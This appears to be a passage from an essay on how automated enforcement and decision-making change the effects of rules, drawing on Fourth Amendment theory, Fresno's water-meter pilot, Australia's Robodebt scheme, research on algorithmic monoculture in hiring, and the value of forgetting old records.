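The principle of least constraint has its own weakness. Before a technology spreads, people have little evidence of the harm it will do, and Surden observes that these interests often come to public attention only after they have eroded. If only known harms count, people who stand to lose a protection often can't prove their case in time. Where a verdict can take away someone's job or freedom, it seems wiser to keep a limit until someone has worked out what it does. Even then, the second question has no technical answer. Surden treats whether a given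 kind of conduct violates privacy as a matter of public policy, and people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about that.

### How courts restore an earlier balance

American judges have dealt with a version of the third question for about a century, in cases about police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and is older than almost every tool the police now use. Orin Kerr (not the Ian Kerr mentioned earlier) argues in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that judges respond to new tools by trying to restore the earlier balance of power. Courts tighten the rules when technology makes evidence much easier for the police to get, and loosen them when it makes evidence much harder to get. Kerr compares judges to drivers who try to keep a constant speed in the mountains by pressing the pedal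 harder uphill and easing off downhill.

To show how tools upset the balance, Kerr imagines a "Year Zero" in which neither the police nor criminals have any tools. Officers can watch people in public and question them, but they need good grounds to make an arrest and usually a warrant to search a home. Then officers get a flashlight, which lets them see into dark places, and criminals get a telephone, which lets them plot together without walking down a street where an officer might see them. If the rules stay the same, each tool changes how much power the police have. Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the Year Zero balance, not that they succeed or that the balance was right.

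In 2001, for example, the Supreme Court required the police to get a warrant before using a thermal imager to detect the heat of marijuana-growing lamps inside a house. Treating the imager as a mere substitute for an officer's eyes would have favoured the police, since an officer may look at a house from the street and the imager was also pointed from outside. Kerr's main example of loosening is the rule that police can search a car without the warrant they would need for a home. In Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, he now describes equilibrium-adjustment as the Court's "adopted methodology". In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), on phone location records, the Court again referred to preserving an earlier degree of privacy.

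Christopher Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, objects that the theory doesn't settle which earlier balance to restore. When the Fourth Amendment was written, people heated their houses with fires, and anyone on the road could tell from the smoke which parts of a house were warm. A judge who wanted to restore that world should have let the police use the imager without a warrant. If the baseline is instead a modern house, where central heating gives off no such signs, the imager reveals much more. Slobogin also complains that the theory ties the law to old concerns. People who know about modern police states may worry more about the mass collection of data than the colonists would have.

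Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that the right comparison is with the time before the new technology arrived, not necessarily the eighteenth century. He conceded that his theory frames hard cases but does not decide them. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book on digital searches, calls the theory too loose and "virtually unfalsifiable", because it fits a court that keeps an old rule and a court that adopts a new one. The review also notes that Kerr rejects one of the Court's best-known adjustments, a 2018 ruling on phone location records.

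These criticisms weaken Kerr's theory more as an explanation of what courts have done than as a description of a task they face. But the baseline problem also affects the three-question test, because a list of the human's limits has to start from some date. Kerr's answer works fairly well here, because a town knows when it switched from an officer to a camera. It works less well when changes come in small steps, as when an officer with a stopwatch gets a radar gun and, years later, a camera replaces the officer. Each step may look minor when compared only with the one before, and Kerr says that judges don't respond to small changes. The list should therefore go back past any earlier step that nobody examined.

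Kerr and Surden also disagree about timing. Kerr wants the Supreme Court to wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because a rule made early is likely to be wrong. Surden wants policymakers to identify a threatened protection before the technology becomes widespread. Kerr's advice makes sense for a court whose constitutional rulings are hard to undo. A town council about to buy cameras has much less reason to wait, because it can revise its rules the following year.

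## Scale: when every violation is caught

For one summer, Fresno, California, tried using water meters to enforce its lawn-watering limits automatically, and the following spring it rewrote its rules. Since the mid-1990s the city had restricted summer lawn watering to three nights a week, and five part-time inspectors looked for violators. By 2013 Fresno had installed smart meters at all 114,508 of its single-family homes. The meters reported water use every fifteen minutes, but at that point the city used them only for billing and finding leaks.

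The inspectors missed almost every violation. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households used more than 300 gallons in an hour at least once when outdoor watering was illegal. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports that the city punished 0.4% of violations. Elsewhere it says that inspectors cited 0.4% of households, but this is a mistake, because the notes to its summary statistics define the figure as the number of warnings and fines divided by the number of hours in which households broke the limit.

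### A summer under the meters

Working with the city, Browne and colleagues randomly assigned households to twelve groups for July to September 2018. Inspectors continued to monitor three groups, and meters monitored the other nine. Meter readings don't show whether water went to a sprinkler or a shower, so the city presumed that anyone who used more than 300, 500 or 700 gallons in a forbidden hour, depending on the group, was watering outdoors. Households also faced either the ordinary fines or fines cut to a half or a quarter of the ordinary amount. The control group, with inspectors and ordinary fines, contained 45% of the households, and each of the other groups contained about 5%.

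Fresno punished only the first violation in any month. Under the ordinary schedule, the first month with a violation brought a warning, the second a $50 fine and the third a $100 fine. The average monthly water bill had been about $79 the summer before.

The researchers analysed 88,904 households, after excluding homes with incomplete or unsuitable records. The share that received a fine rose from 0.1% under the inspectors to 14.3% under the meters. Violations fell by 17%, from about 3.7 to 3.1 per household per month, and water use fell by about 3%.

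Complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%, according to Browne and colleagues. Their results table implies a smaller rise of about 640%, from roughly 0.12% of households complaining in a given month to 0.92%. On either figure, fewer than one household in a hundred complained in any month, but the city could not keep up and stopped issuing penalties from August 1 to 12 so that staff could work through a backlog of calls. Residents also phoned city council members, some of whom began to talk about "Big Brother".

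Fresno suspended fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to allow more hours of watering, raise the limit to 400 gallons an hour and forbid fines based on meter readings, so the city went back to its inspectors.

Other cities might see less anger. Fresno's residents had resisted water meters for years, and a taxpayers' group had sued to stop the meters in 2006. Some callers also objected to the experiment itself, which gave neighbours different limits and fines by lottery. Still, the number of notices doesn't explain all the calls. Among households that received a warning, those monitored by meters were about 50% more likely to call than those monitored by inspectors.

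The verdicts also differed somewhat, because an inspector sees a wet lawn, while the meter only registers a high flow of water. During the pilot, 176 callers disputed a notice because they had been filling, draining or using a pool or home spa. But even a perfect meter would have raised the number of fines enormously, because the inspectors' short hours had protected nearly everyone who watered on the wrong night. Surden calls this kind of limit a "latent structural constraint."

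### The same fine becomes a different penalty

Browne and colleagues rely on the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which the cost of breaking a rule depends on the chance of detection and the size of the punishment. In its simplest form:

expected penalty = detection rate × fine

If inspectors catch 0.4% of violations and the fine is $50, a violation costs the violator $0.20 on average. If meters catch every violation, a violation costs $50. The expected penalty is 250 times as large, even though the city hasn't changed the fine.

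This is a simplification, since Fresno's first fine was $0 and the city punished at most one violation a month. Suppose a household waters its lawn for one forbidden hour every week from July to September. Under the inspectors, it has about a one in twenty chance of receiving any notice. The first notice would only be a warning, so on average the household would pay a few cents over the summer. Under the meters, it gets a warning in July, a $50 fine in August and a $100 fine in September, which together come to nearly two months' water bills.

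Lawmakers who expect officers to catch few offenders have a reason to set a high fine, because it has to deter people who will probably not be caught. That reason disappears once a machine catches everyone, but until somebody changes the fine, the city keeps imposing an amount that nobody chose for these conditions.

If $50 is a fair punishment for one hour of forbidden watering, however many other people pay it, then every offender deserves the fine, and those who escaped it in the past were simply lucky. But a council that expected to fine one household in seven might well have picked a smaller sum. Fresno's council did halve its maximum fine after the pilot, from $200 to $100, though it banned automatic fines in the same vote, so the cut may just reflect the general anger.

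### The same error rate produces more errors

Suppose 1% of a judge's verdicts are false accusations. A human inspector who decides 500 cases a year falsely accuses 5 people. A machine with the same error rate that decides 10 million cases a year falsely accuses 100,000. A contest like Volokh's would rank the two as equals because it compares how well they judge the same cases.

The number of people who correct mistakes doesn't grow in the same way. An appeals office that can hear 50 cases a year can hear all 5 of the inspector's victims, but only one in 2,000 of the machine's. Even if each appeal took a clerk an hour, 100,000 appeals would keep more than fifty clerks busy for a year. Fresno had this problem on a small scale. Browne and colleagues based the number of households put under the meters on how many calls the city could handle, and the city still fell behind.

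The proportion of accusations that are false can also rise. Inspectors with little time tend to look where they already suspect something, while a machine can check everybody. A test might catch every guilty person but also flag 1% of innocent people. An inspector who uses it on 500 suspects, half of them guilty, will accuse 250 guilty people and two or three innocent ones. A machine that uses it on 10 million people, of whom 1% are guilty, will accuse 100,000 guilty people and 99,000 innocent ones. Nearly half of the machine's accusations are false, even though the test is the same.

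A machine may make fewer mistakes than a person, but to falsely accuse only 5 people in 10 million cases, it would have to be 20,000 times as accurate as the inspector. That standard is too high, and probably the wrong one, since the machine also catches many more offenders. It seems more reasonable to require that a falsely accused person have as good a chance of a hearing as before. The institution would then have to expand its appeals process as accusations increase, and pay for this with what it saves on inspectors.

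### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded repayment of welfare benefits that the government believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. The scheme used simple automation, not AI. *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* (Bushell-Embling, 2023) quotes the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel, who called the scheme "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale".

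Its central method was income averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services used it:

1. The department obtained a person's income for the year from the tax office.
2. It divided that income evenly among the year's fortnights.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight.
4. Where the average was higher, it asked the person to show that they had not under-reported.
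5. If the person failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

Someone might earn $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then spend January to June as a student, on benefits and without a job. Her income for the Australian tax year, which starts in July, is $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight. She truthfully reported earning nothing while she studied, but averaging makes it look as if she concealed $500 in each of those fortnights. The law based her benefit on what she earned in each fortnight, so she owes nothing. The Commission's expert witness, writing for Austaxpolicy, pointed out that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

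The department had reason to know this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was only a reason to investigate further. According to the Royal Commission, the department selected about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if questions remained, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers seldom averaged a person's income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the pay had been regular.

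Robodebt removed the officer's inquiry and left recipients to disprove the debt. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, the number of files its officers used to review in a year. The Royal Commission found that by late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

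The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and it stated that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income or calculated payments. This assurance is the mere substitution argument in an official document, and the Royal Commission found it false. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later concluded that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading another department while preparing the proposal. It made a similar finding against a second official, who had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government.

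Appeals did little to stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because averaging alone could not prove that anyone had been overpaid. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to answer enquiries, and the expected savings shrank.

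In November 2019, after two court challenges and advice from the Solicitor-General, the Australian government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. The Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful demands at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. It announced in 2020 that it would refund the money and cancel the debts, and it paid a further $112 million under a settlement in 2021.

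The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the first settlement, and in June 2026 Beach approved a new one worth up to $548.5 million on top of the old. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of this as compensation, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Up to another $60 million will pay for running the settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm in charge expects to finish the simplest payments by March 2027. Payments on claims that people have to assess individually won't start until mid-2028.

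Robodebt is not a clean test of scale, because its verdicts were also much worse than the officers'. Averaging without other evidence would have been wrong even if a clerk had done it by hand to ten people. But a clerk would probably have heard from some of those people before reaching the hundredth case, and an officer who read the files would have noticed the students. The program applied the rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and the department had removed the step at which someone might have questioned it.

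The Royal Commission recommended that when government automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, and agencies should explain the process in plain language and make its rules available to independent experts. Publishing the rules would have helped a great deal here, since anyone who has worked irregular hours can see the flaw in averaging. A clear path to review helps only if the agency employs enough reviewers.

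### Is full enforcement fairer?

Defenders of automated enforcement can say that the old system was unfair too. When inspectors catch 0.4% of violations, punishment depends largely on bad luck, or on living on a street the inspector often drives down. Meters apply the same rule to everyone, the kind of equality Sparks and Jayaram hoped automation would bring. They also deter violations. Most of the water saved in Fresno seems to have come from households that never received a notice. If the fines are too harsh once every violation is caught, the city can lower them.

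Much of this is right. Fresno's results even suggest that lower fines would do little to reduce compliance, since the size of the fine made no clear difference to violations or water use. The complaints also don't prove that the meters were unjust. Wealthy households and heavy water users complained the most, and a fair rule may well annoy people who have been using more than their share.

However, lower fines did not solve Fresno's political problem. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that lower fines had no effect on complaints. Their detailed results are a little more favourable to them. The table shows how many more households per hundred complained in a month under the meters than in the control group.

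| Limit under the meters | Ordinary fines | Half fines | Quarter fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 gallons an hour | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 500 gallons an hour | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 700 gallons an hour | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

At the strictest limit, cutting fines to a quarter of their ordinary level reduced the extra complaints by almost a third, but households still complained about twelve times as often as the control group. Raising the limit reduced complaints far more. About 57% of households received a warning under the 300-gallon limit with ordinary fines, compared with about 17% under the 700-gallon limit, so complaints seem to have depended more on how many people the city accused than on how much it charged them. But the higher limit also gave up most of the water savings.

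These results don't show that residents would reject even a very small fine, because nobody in the experiment faced one low enough to offset the rise in detection. A quarter of $50 is $12.50, more than sixty times the $0.20 that a violation used to cost on average. The trial was also short, and fines appeared on the following month's bill, so many households had barely seen one by the time the trial ended.

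To restore the old expected penalty, Fresno would have had to charge about 20 cents per violation. A fine that small is closer to a price for water than a punishment, and the city could have had much the same effect by charging more for water at certain hours. Browne and colleagues note that utilities usually avoid charging the full social cost of water, for political and ethical reasons, and rely on rules instead. A council that automates those rules may therefore have to reopen the argument about prices that it had avoided by using rules.

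## One judge for everyone: shared errors

Automation can concentrate mistakes on the same people as well as multiply them. Suppose ten inspectors each visit the same 1,000 shops and wrongly accuse 1% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 96 shops face at least one false accusation, and hardly any face more than two. If ten copies of one program replace the inspectors and also wrongly accuse 1%, the same ten shops are falsely accused every time. Both arrangements produce 100 false accusations, so comparing error rates wouldn't reveal the difference.

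Computer scientists call it "monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. In the abstract of a 2025 talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls it fortunate that different people usually make different mistakes. When many decision-makers use one model, it can wrongly reject the same person again and again.

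A more accurate program doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose each human official wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, and a program wrongly refuses 5%. A person refused by one official can ask another, and if the officials err independently, both will refuse only 1% of valid claims. A second copy of the program would refuse the same 5% as the first, so more valid claims fail than with two officials, even though the program is more accurate than either one.

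### What nine judges are worth

Real judges are rarely either independent or identical. The correlation of their errors, ρ, measures where they fall in between. It is 0 if one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether another has made it too, and 1 if they always go wrong together. For n judges, the effective number of independent judges is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. If n independent judges score the same essay, each with an error variance of v, their average score has an error variance of v/n. If the judges' errors are correlated, they cancel out less, and the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable.

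Nine judges with ρ = 0.5 are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent judges. A hundred are worth 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which here is 2. If ρ is only 0.1, nine judges are worth 5 and the limit is 10. Copies of one model that always err together are worth one judge, however many there are. Kohli found that even nine different models used as graders were worth only about 2.2 judges, roughly half the figure for panels of people.

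The formula assumes that every pair of judges is about equally correlated and that someone pools their verdicts. Employers don't usually pool theirs. Each one hires from the candidates the others have left, and the effect of a shared algorithm is then harder to predict.

### A better algorithm and worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms can each be right to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still hire worse people as a result. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that its rival can also use, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The two firms' recruiters rank candidates independently, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.

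In a simplified case, there are three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. Each firm's recruiters rank the strong candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does better, ranking the strong candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the strong candidate only when it ranks that candidate last, which happens 15% of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiters, the firm that hires first picks a weak candidate 40% of the time. The second firm then chooses between the strong candidate and the remaining weak one, and gets it wrong 30% of the time. It does so whenever its recruiters rank the strong candidate last, and in half the cases where they rank the strong candidate second. In the other half, the first firm has already taken the weak candidate they preferred. Both firms therefore miss the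 strong candidate only 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3).

The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. So both adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because each driver takes the route that looks fastest.

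The strong candidate is most likely to get a job, with a 91% chance, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other doesn't. This complicates the mere substitution argument, which considers one replacement at a time. The first firm to replace its recruiters adds a better judge whose errors differ from those of the other firm's recruiters. When the second firm makes the same replacement, the candidate no longer gets an independent second opinion, because both firms now use the same algorithm.

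Kleinberg and Raghavan give similar advice to a committee with two posts to fill. Under the conditions of their theorem, the committee should hire its top choice, then meet the next day and rank the remaining candidates again, rather than automatically hire the runner-up.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. In one case with three candidates, the shared algorithm lowers the total quality of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average hire scores 0.551 instead of 0.552 on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no loss if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, and in one standard model of ranking a loss never occurs. The result therefore shows that sharing an algorithm can be a mistake, but not that it usually is. A firm can't tell whether it is a mistake just by testing the algorithm against its own recruiters, and Kleinberg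 and Raghavan point out that a small, steady loss would be hard to notice.

### The same people shut out

Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman are more concerned about the people who are rejected. In 2022 they argued that a single employer with a foolish rule, such as interviewing only people in purple shoelaces, does not wrong the applicants it turns away. Employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently, and the applicants can apply elsewhere. But if most employers use the same algorithm, the people it rejects have almost nowhere else to apply. Shutting someone out of a whole area of life needs a justification, and a quirk in the software isn't one. They add that even a sensible rule may not justify so much exclusion, because its only justification is that it benefits employers.

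If the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data happen to have been terrible employees, the model might reject every Williams graduate at every firm that uses it. Buying from several vendors may not help, because vendors often train their models on the same data.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, reach a similar view using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow places people must pass through to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects, and the more strictly it bars those who fail. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's example, a society gives all its rewards to warriors and selects them by a contest at age sixteen. Even if every child had the same training, one who could have become a fine warrior could fail because the contest measured the wrong skills.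 Jain and colleagues conclude that people need several ways to be assessed as well as several careers to aim for.

Creel and Hellman propose randomisation as a remedy. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. One might find nine of the ten best applicants and miss Juan, while another finds nine and misses Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. If the system picks a model at random for each decision, both applicants will get interviews at some firms, and the employers lose little or nothing.

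*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, 2026) provides some evidence from real job applications. It covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. A model for each position then recommended the applicants who played most like the employer's existing staff. The models mostly differed, but they reused each applicant's stored game results for up to 330 days.

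Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got none, though there were only 522 people in that group. Both rates were higher than independent decisions would have produced. The team also ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the models, and no applicant was rejected by all of them. But people don't apply everywhere, and applicants who applied to a realistic range of positions would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

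For contrast, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies' decisions looked independent. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which left employers less to agree about. Real applicants vary in ability, and good judges would often agree about them. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they acknowledge that they can't say whether people rejected for every position they applied for would have done the jobs well. Their data show correlated verdicts, some of which may have been correct.

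### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the objection about exclusion overlooks how hiring works. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem. They consider the extreme case in which all firms hire entirely by algorithm and share one ranking. The first firm takes the top candidate, the next firm takes the runner-up, and so on, so a candidate rejected by one firm may well be hired by the next. The number of people without a job stays the same as long as the number of jobs and the number of candidates do.

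Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. There are six ways to rank three candidates. If the firms share a ranking, C misses out when C comes last, which happens in 2 of the 6 rankings. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs. C misses out in two situations:

- Firm 1 puts A first (2 of its 6 rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (3 of its 6), which makes 6 pairs.
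- Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C, which makes another 6.

That makes 12 of 36 pairs, again one in three.

Critics could answer that if a firm hires everyone above a certain score, varied algorithms would give more people a job. Hedden and Raghavan point out that this assumes more jobs, which variety among algorithms is unlikely to create.

Their example treats every ranking as equally likely, so it can't show who misses out when an algorithm has a particular bias. Hedden and Raghavan discuss this separately. If every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, sharing one is certain to shut out a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture still could. They also expect bias to be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

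Some critics say a mixture at least gives more people a chance. The philosopher John Broome argues that people with equal claims to something they can't share should have equal chances of getting it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that job candidates don't have equal claims, because some are better qualified. Even if fairness required giving two candidates chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the better one for certain would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

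They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people every year, since a decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Separate algorithms can exclude the same person just as persistently. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, then B misses out, and B misses out again if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

This is a good answer to the claim that sharing an algorithm puts more people out of work, but it is less convincing about the people the algorithm misjudges. A Williams graduate can gain experience but can't change where they went to college. If the shared model scores the degree low enough, the same people will keep ending up near the bottom. Someone else gets each job they don't get, so the unemployment figures stay the same. But the people who are rejected every time can still complain, and the original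 complaint was about them.

### Combining what the firms know

Hedden and Raghavan concede more to a different objection, that a shared algorithm wastes information. Many separate judges together notice more than one judge of similar quality does, and they try out more candidates. If someone starts badly through bad luck and every firm sees the same record, perhaps no firm will give that person a second chance, whereas firms with separate records might. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a model where each user picks whichever of two options has the better record so far, users who share all their information are more likely, over a long enough period, to end up wrong about which option is better.

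Hiring limits this problem because firms can't all hire the same person, so some have to try candidates lower down the list. Even so, separate algorithms outperformed a single ordinary one in the simulations.

One proposed solution is to combine the firms' algorithms into one. In one set of simulations, firms estimated the true value of each of 1,000 candidates with some error, and the combined algorithm averaged all the firms' estimates for each candidate. It selected the best candidates. Separate algorithms did nearly as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worse. A combined algorithm can always do at least as well as separate ones because it could reproduce their decisions.

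Averaging helps less when the estimates' errors are more correlated. The simulations used independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan admit is unrealistic. Algorithms often train on overlapping data, and human recruiters share biases too, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a hundred estimates is less accurate than averaging two independent ones. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that combining estimates is practical. Someone would have to keep asking every hiring manager for their views, and the firms bought an algorithm partly to avoid that.

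Averaging models into one combined algorithm reduces the number of mistakes, but anyone the algorithm misjudges is misjudged everywhere it is used. Creel and Hellman's alternative, choosing at random among equally good models, leaves the average error rate unchanged but spreads the mistakes across more people. An employer who cares only about good hires would prefer averaging, while someone who has been turned down twenty times might reasonably prefer random choice.

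### Fines, benefits and parole

The reply about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to many of the judgments discussed so far. A town can fine any number of drivers, and a parole board can release every prisoner it hears or none. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this limit with the example of film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor. They accept that a shared ranking would probably exclude more people in such cases, and they leave criminal justice and medicine to future work.

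Suppose 1,000 prisoners are ready for release, and each gets up to two hearings. A human board wrongly refuses 20% of them. If a second board's errors are independent of the first's, 40 prisoners stay in prison after both hearings. A program that wrongly refuses only 10%, and is given the same file both times, refuses the same 100 prisoners twice. Nobody else is released in their place, so the program wrongly keeps 60 more people in prison than the boards do, even though its error rate is half theirs.

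Variety also helps people who should not succeed. Suppose another 1,000 prisoners are still dangerous, and a human board wrongly releases 20% of them at each hearing. After two independent hearings, 360 are free. A program with a 10% error rate releases only 100, because it makes the same errors at both hearings. A government might well prefer the program on these figures, but it would have to defend trading some prisoners' liberty for public safety.

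When a single adverse verdict can do harm, as with fines, separate judges wrong more people. In the shops example, the ten inspectors falsely accused about 96 shops and the program only ten. The program could still do more damage to each shop it wrongs, because ten mistaken fines might close a business and one is usually a nuisance. However, a consistent mistake is easier to trace and correct, as Hedden and Raghavan say of bias. Robodebt gives limited support for this. Its averaging method misjudged people with irregular earnings in the same way, so one legal argument could cover hundreds of thousands of debts, but stopping the scheme still took years.

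When someone is wrongly refused a benefit, another applicant gains only if the supply is limited. If a city has 500 public flats to allocate, a family that wrongly loses its place makes room for another, much as in hiring. But a wrong refusal helps no other claimant when everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the payment.

Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, applies Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem to courts and warns that a shared model could lower the overall quality of legal decisions. The analogy is loose, because the theorem concerns firms that compete for the same candidates, and courts don't compete for defendants. Corbo's more specific worry, that every court might overlook the same extenuating circumstances, doesn't depend on the theorem. Courts also lack a safeguard that Hedden and Raghavan rely on in business. A firm can profit by finding good people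 whom the shared algorithm has missed, but a parole board doesn't profit by releasing a prisoner whom another board wrongly refused.

An agency that uses one program for all its first decisions can still provide a second opinion through appeals. Appeals help more when the reviewers make different mistakes from the program. If the program wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims, the reviewers would wrongly refuse 10%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of valid claims are still refused after an appeal. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 3.8%, and appeals correct only about a quarter of the program's mistakes. Reviewers who read the program's verdict before forming their own view are likely to be closer to 3.8%.

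## Memory: records that do not fade

A second official's opinion is fresh only if the first official's verdict hasn't influenced it. People who appeared before human judges often got a fresh start without asking for one. Officials remembered old cases vaguely, and a fault from ten years ago mattered less to them than one from last week. Clerks misfiled papers, or threw them out when the cabinets were full. When an official retired, or the person moved to another town, the next official might know nothing about the person's past.

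A program that replaces these officials might reach the same verdict given the same information, but it will usually have more, because it can change how long a record lasts, how easily someone can find it and how often it counts.

*Data retention and the panoptic society*, which Johnson wrote with Jean-François Blanchette in 2002, points out that institutions that kept records on paper eventually discarded them by default. Often nobody thought of this as a policy, since it depended on storage space and the budget for filing cabinets. Cheap digital storage reversed the default, so someone now has to act to get rid of a record.

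Computers don't always preserve records better than paper does. Blanchette and Johnson quote the archivist of Westchester County, New York, who still had the county's first record book, from 1684, but could no longer read its computer tapes from 1977. But the old book, like the paper court files that Surden describes, is hard to search, so a searchable database exposes people more, even if it lasts only twenty years.

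When people make the decisions, a record that is easy to find may still count only occasionally. If someone with an old conviction applies for ten licences, and each licensing officer has a one in five chance of coming across it, the applicant will have to answer for it twice on average. If a program checks every application against the database, the applicant will have to answer for it all ten times.

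Each change has its own remedy. An agency can delete a record, hide it from most users, or keep it in view and give it less weight as it ages. For example, a program could halve the weight of a fault every five years:

weight after *t* years = 0.5^(*t*/5)

If a fault's weight halved every five years, a ten-year-old fault would count for a quarter as much as a new one. This resembles the way a person's memory fades, except that somebody has to choose the rate.

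### The case for forgetting

Blanchette and Johnson argue that forgetting benefits society as well as the person whose past is forgotten. People who expect every act to follow them for life will hesitate before doing anything unusual, and a democracy needs citizens who think critically and act on their own plans. Blanchette and Johnson emphasize the benefit to society partly for tactical reasons, because they agree with the political scientist Priscilla Regan that privacy usually loses when people weigh it, as one individual's interest, against law enforcement or efficiency.

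They find support in three areas of American law. Bankruptcy cancels debts so that people can start again, but they doubt that sympathy alone would have produced it. Creditors gained too, because bankruptcy gathers the debtor's assets and shares them out fairly. Juvenile justice also serves both sides, since society has an interest in young offenders growing into law-abiding adults. In the 1990s Virginia automatically expunged most juvenile records when the person turned 19, if five years had passed since their last contact with the court. The age was 29 for offences that would have been felonies if an adult had committed them.

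Credit reporting is the closest of the three to automated judging, because lenders pay credit bureaus to find past failures. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1971 made bureaus drop most unfavourable information after seven years, with large exceptions that included reports for bigger loans and better-paid jobs. An administrative judge also found that the credit bureau Equifax had evaded the rule. In some reports, Equifax wrote that the Act prevented it from giving any more information from a former employer, but only when it believed it held unfavourable information too old to report. Readers who understood the hint could infer that Equifax held such information, even though the law was meant to keep it from them.

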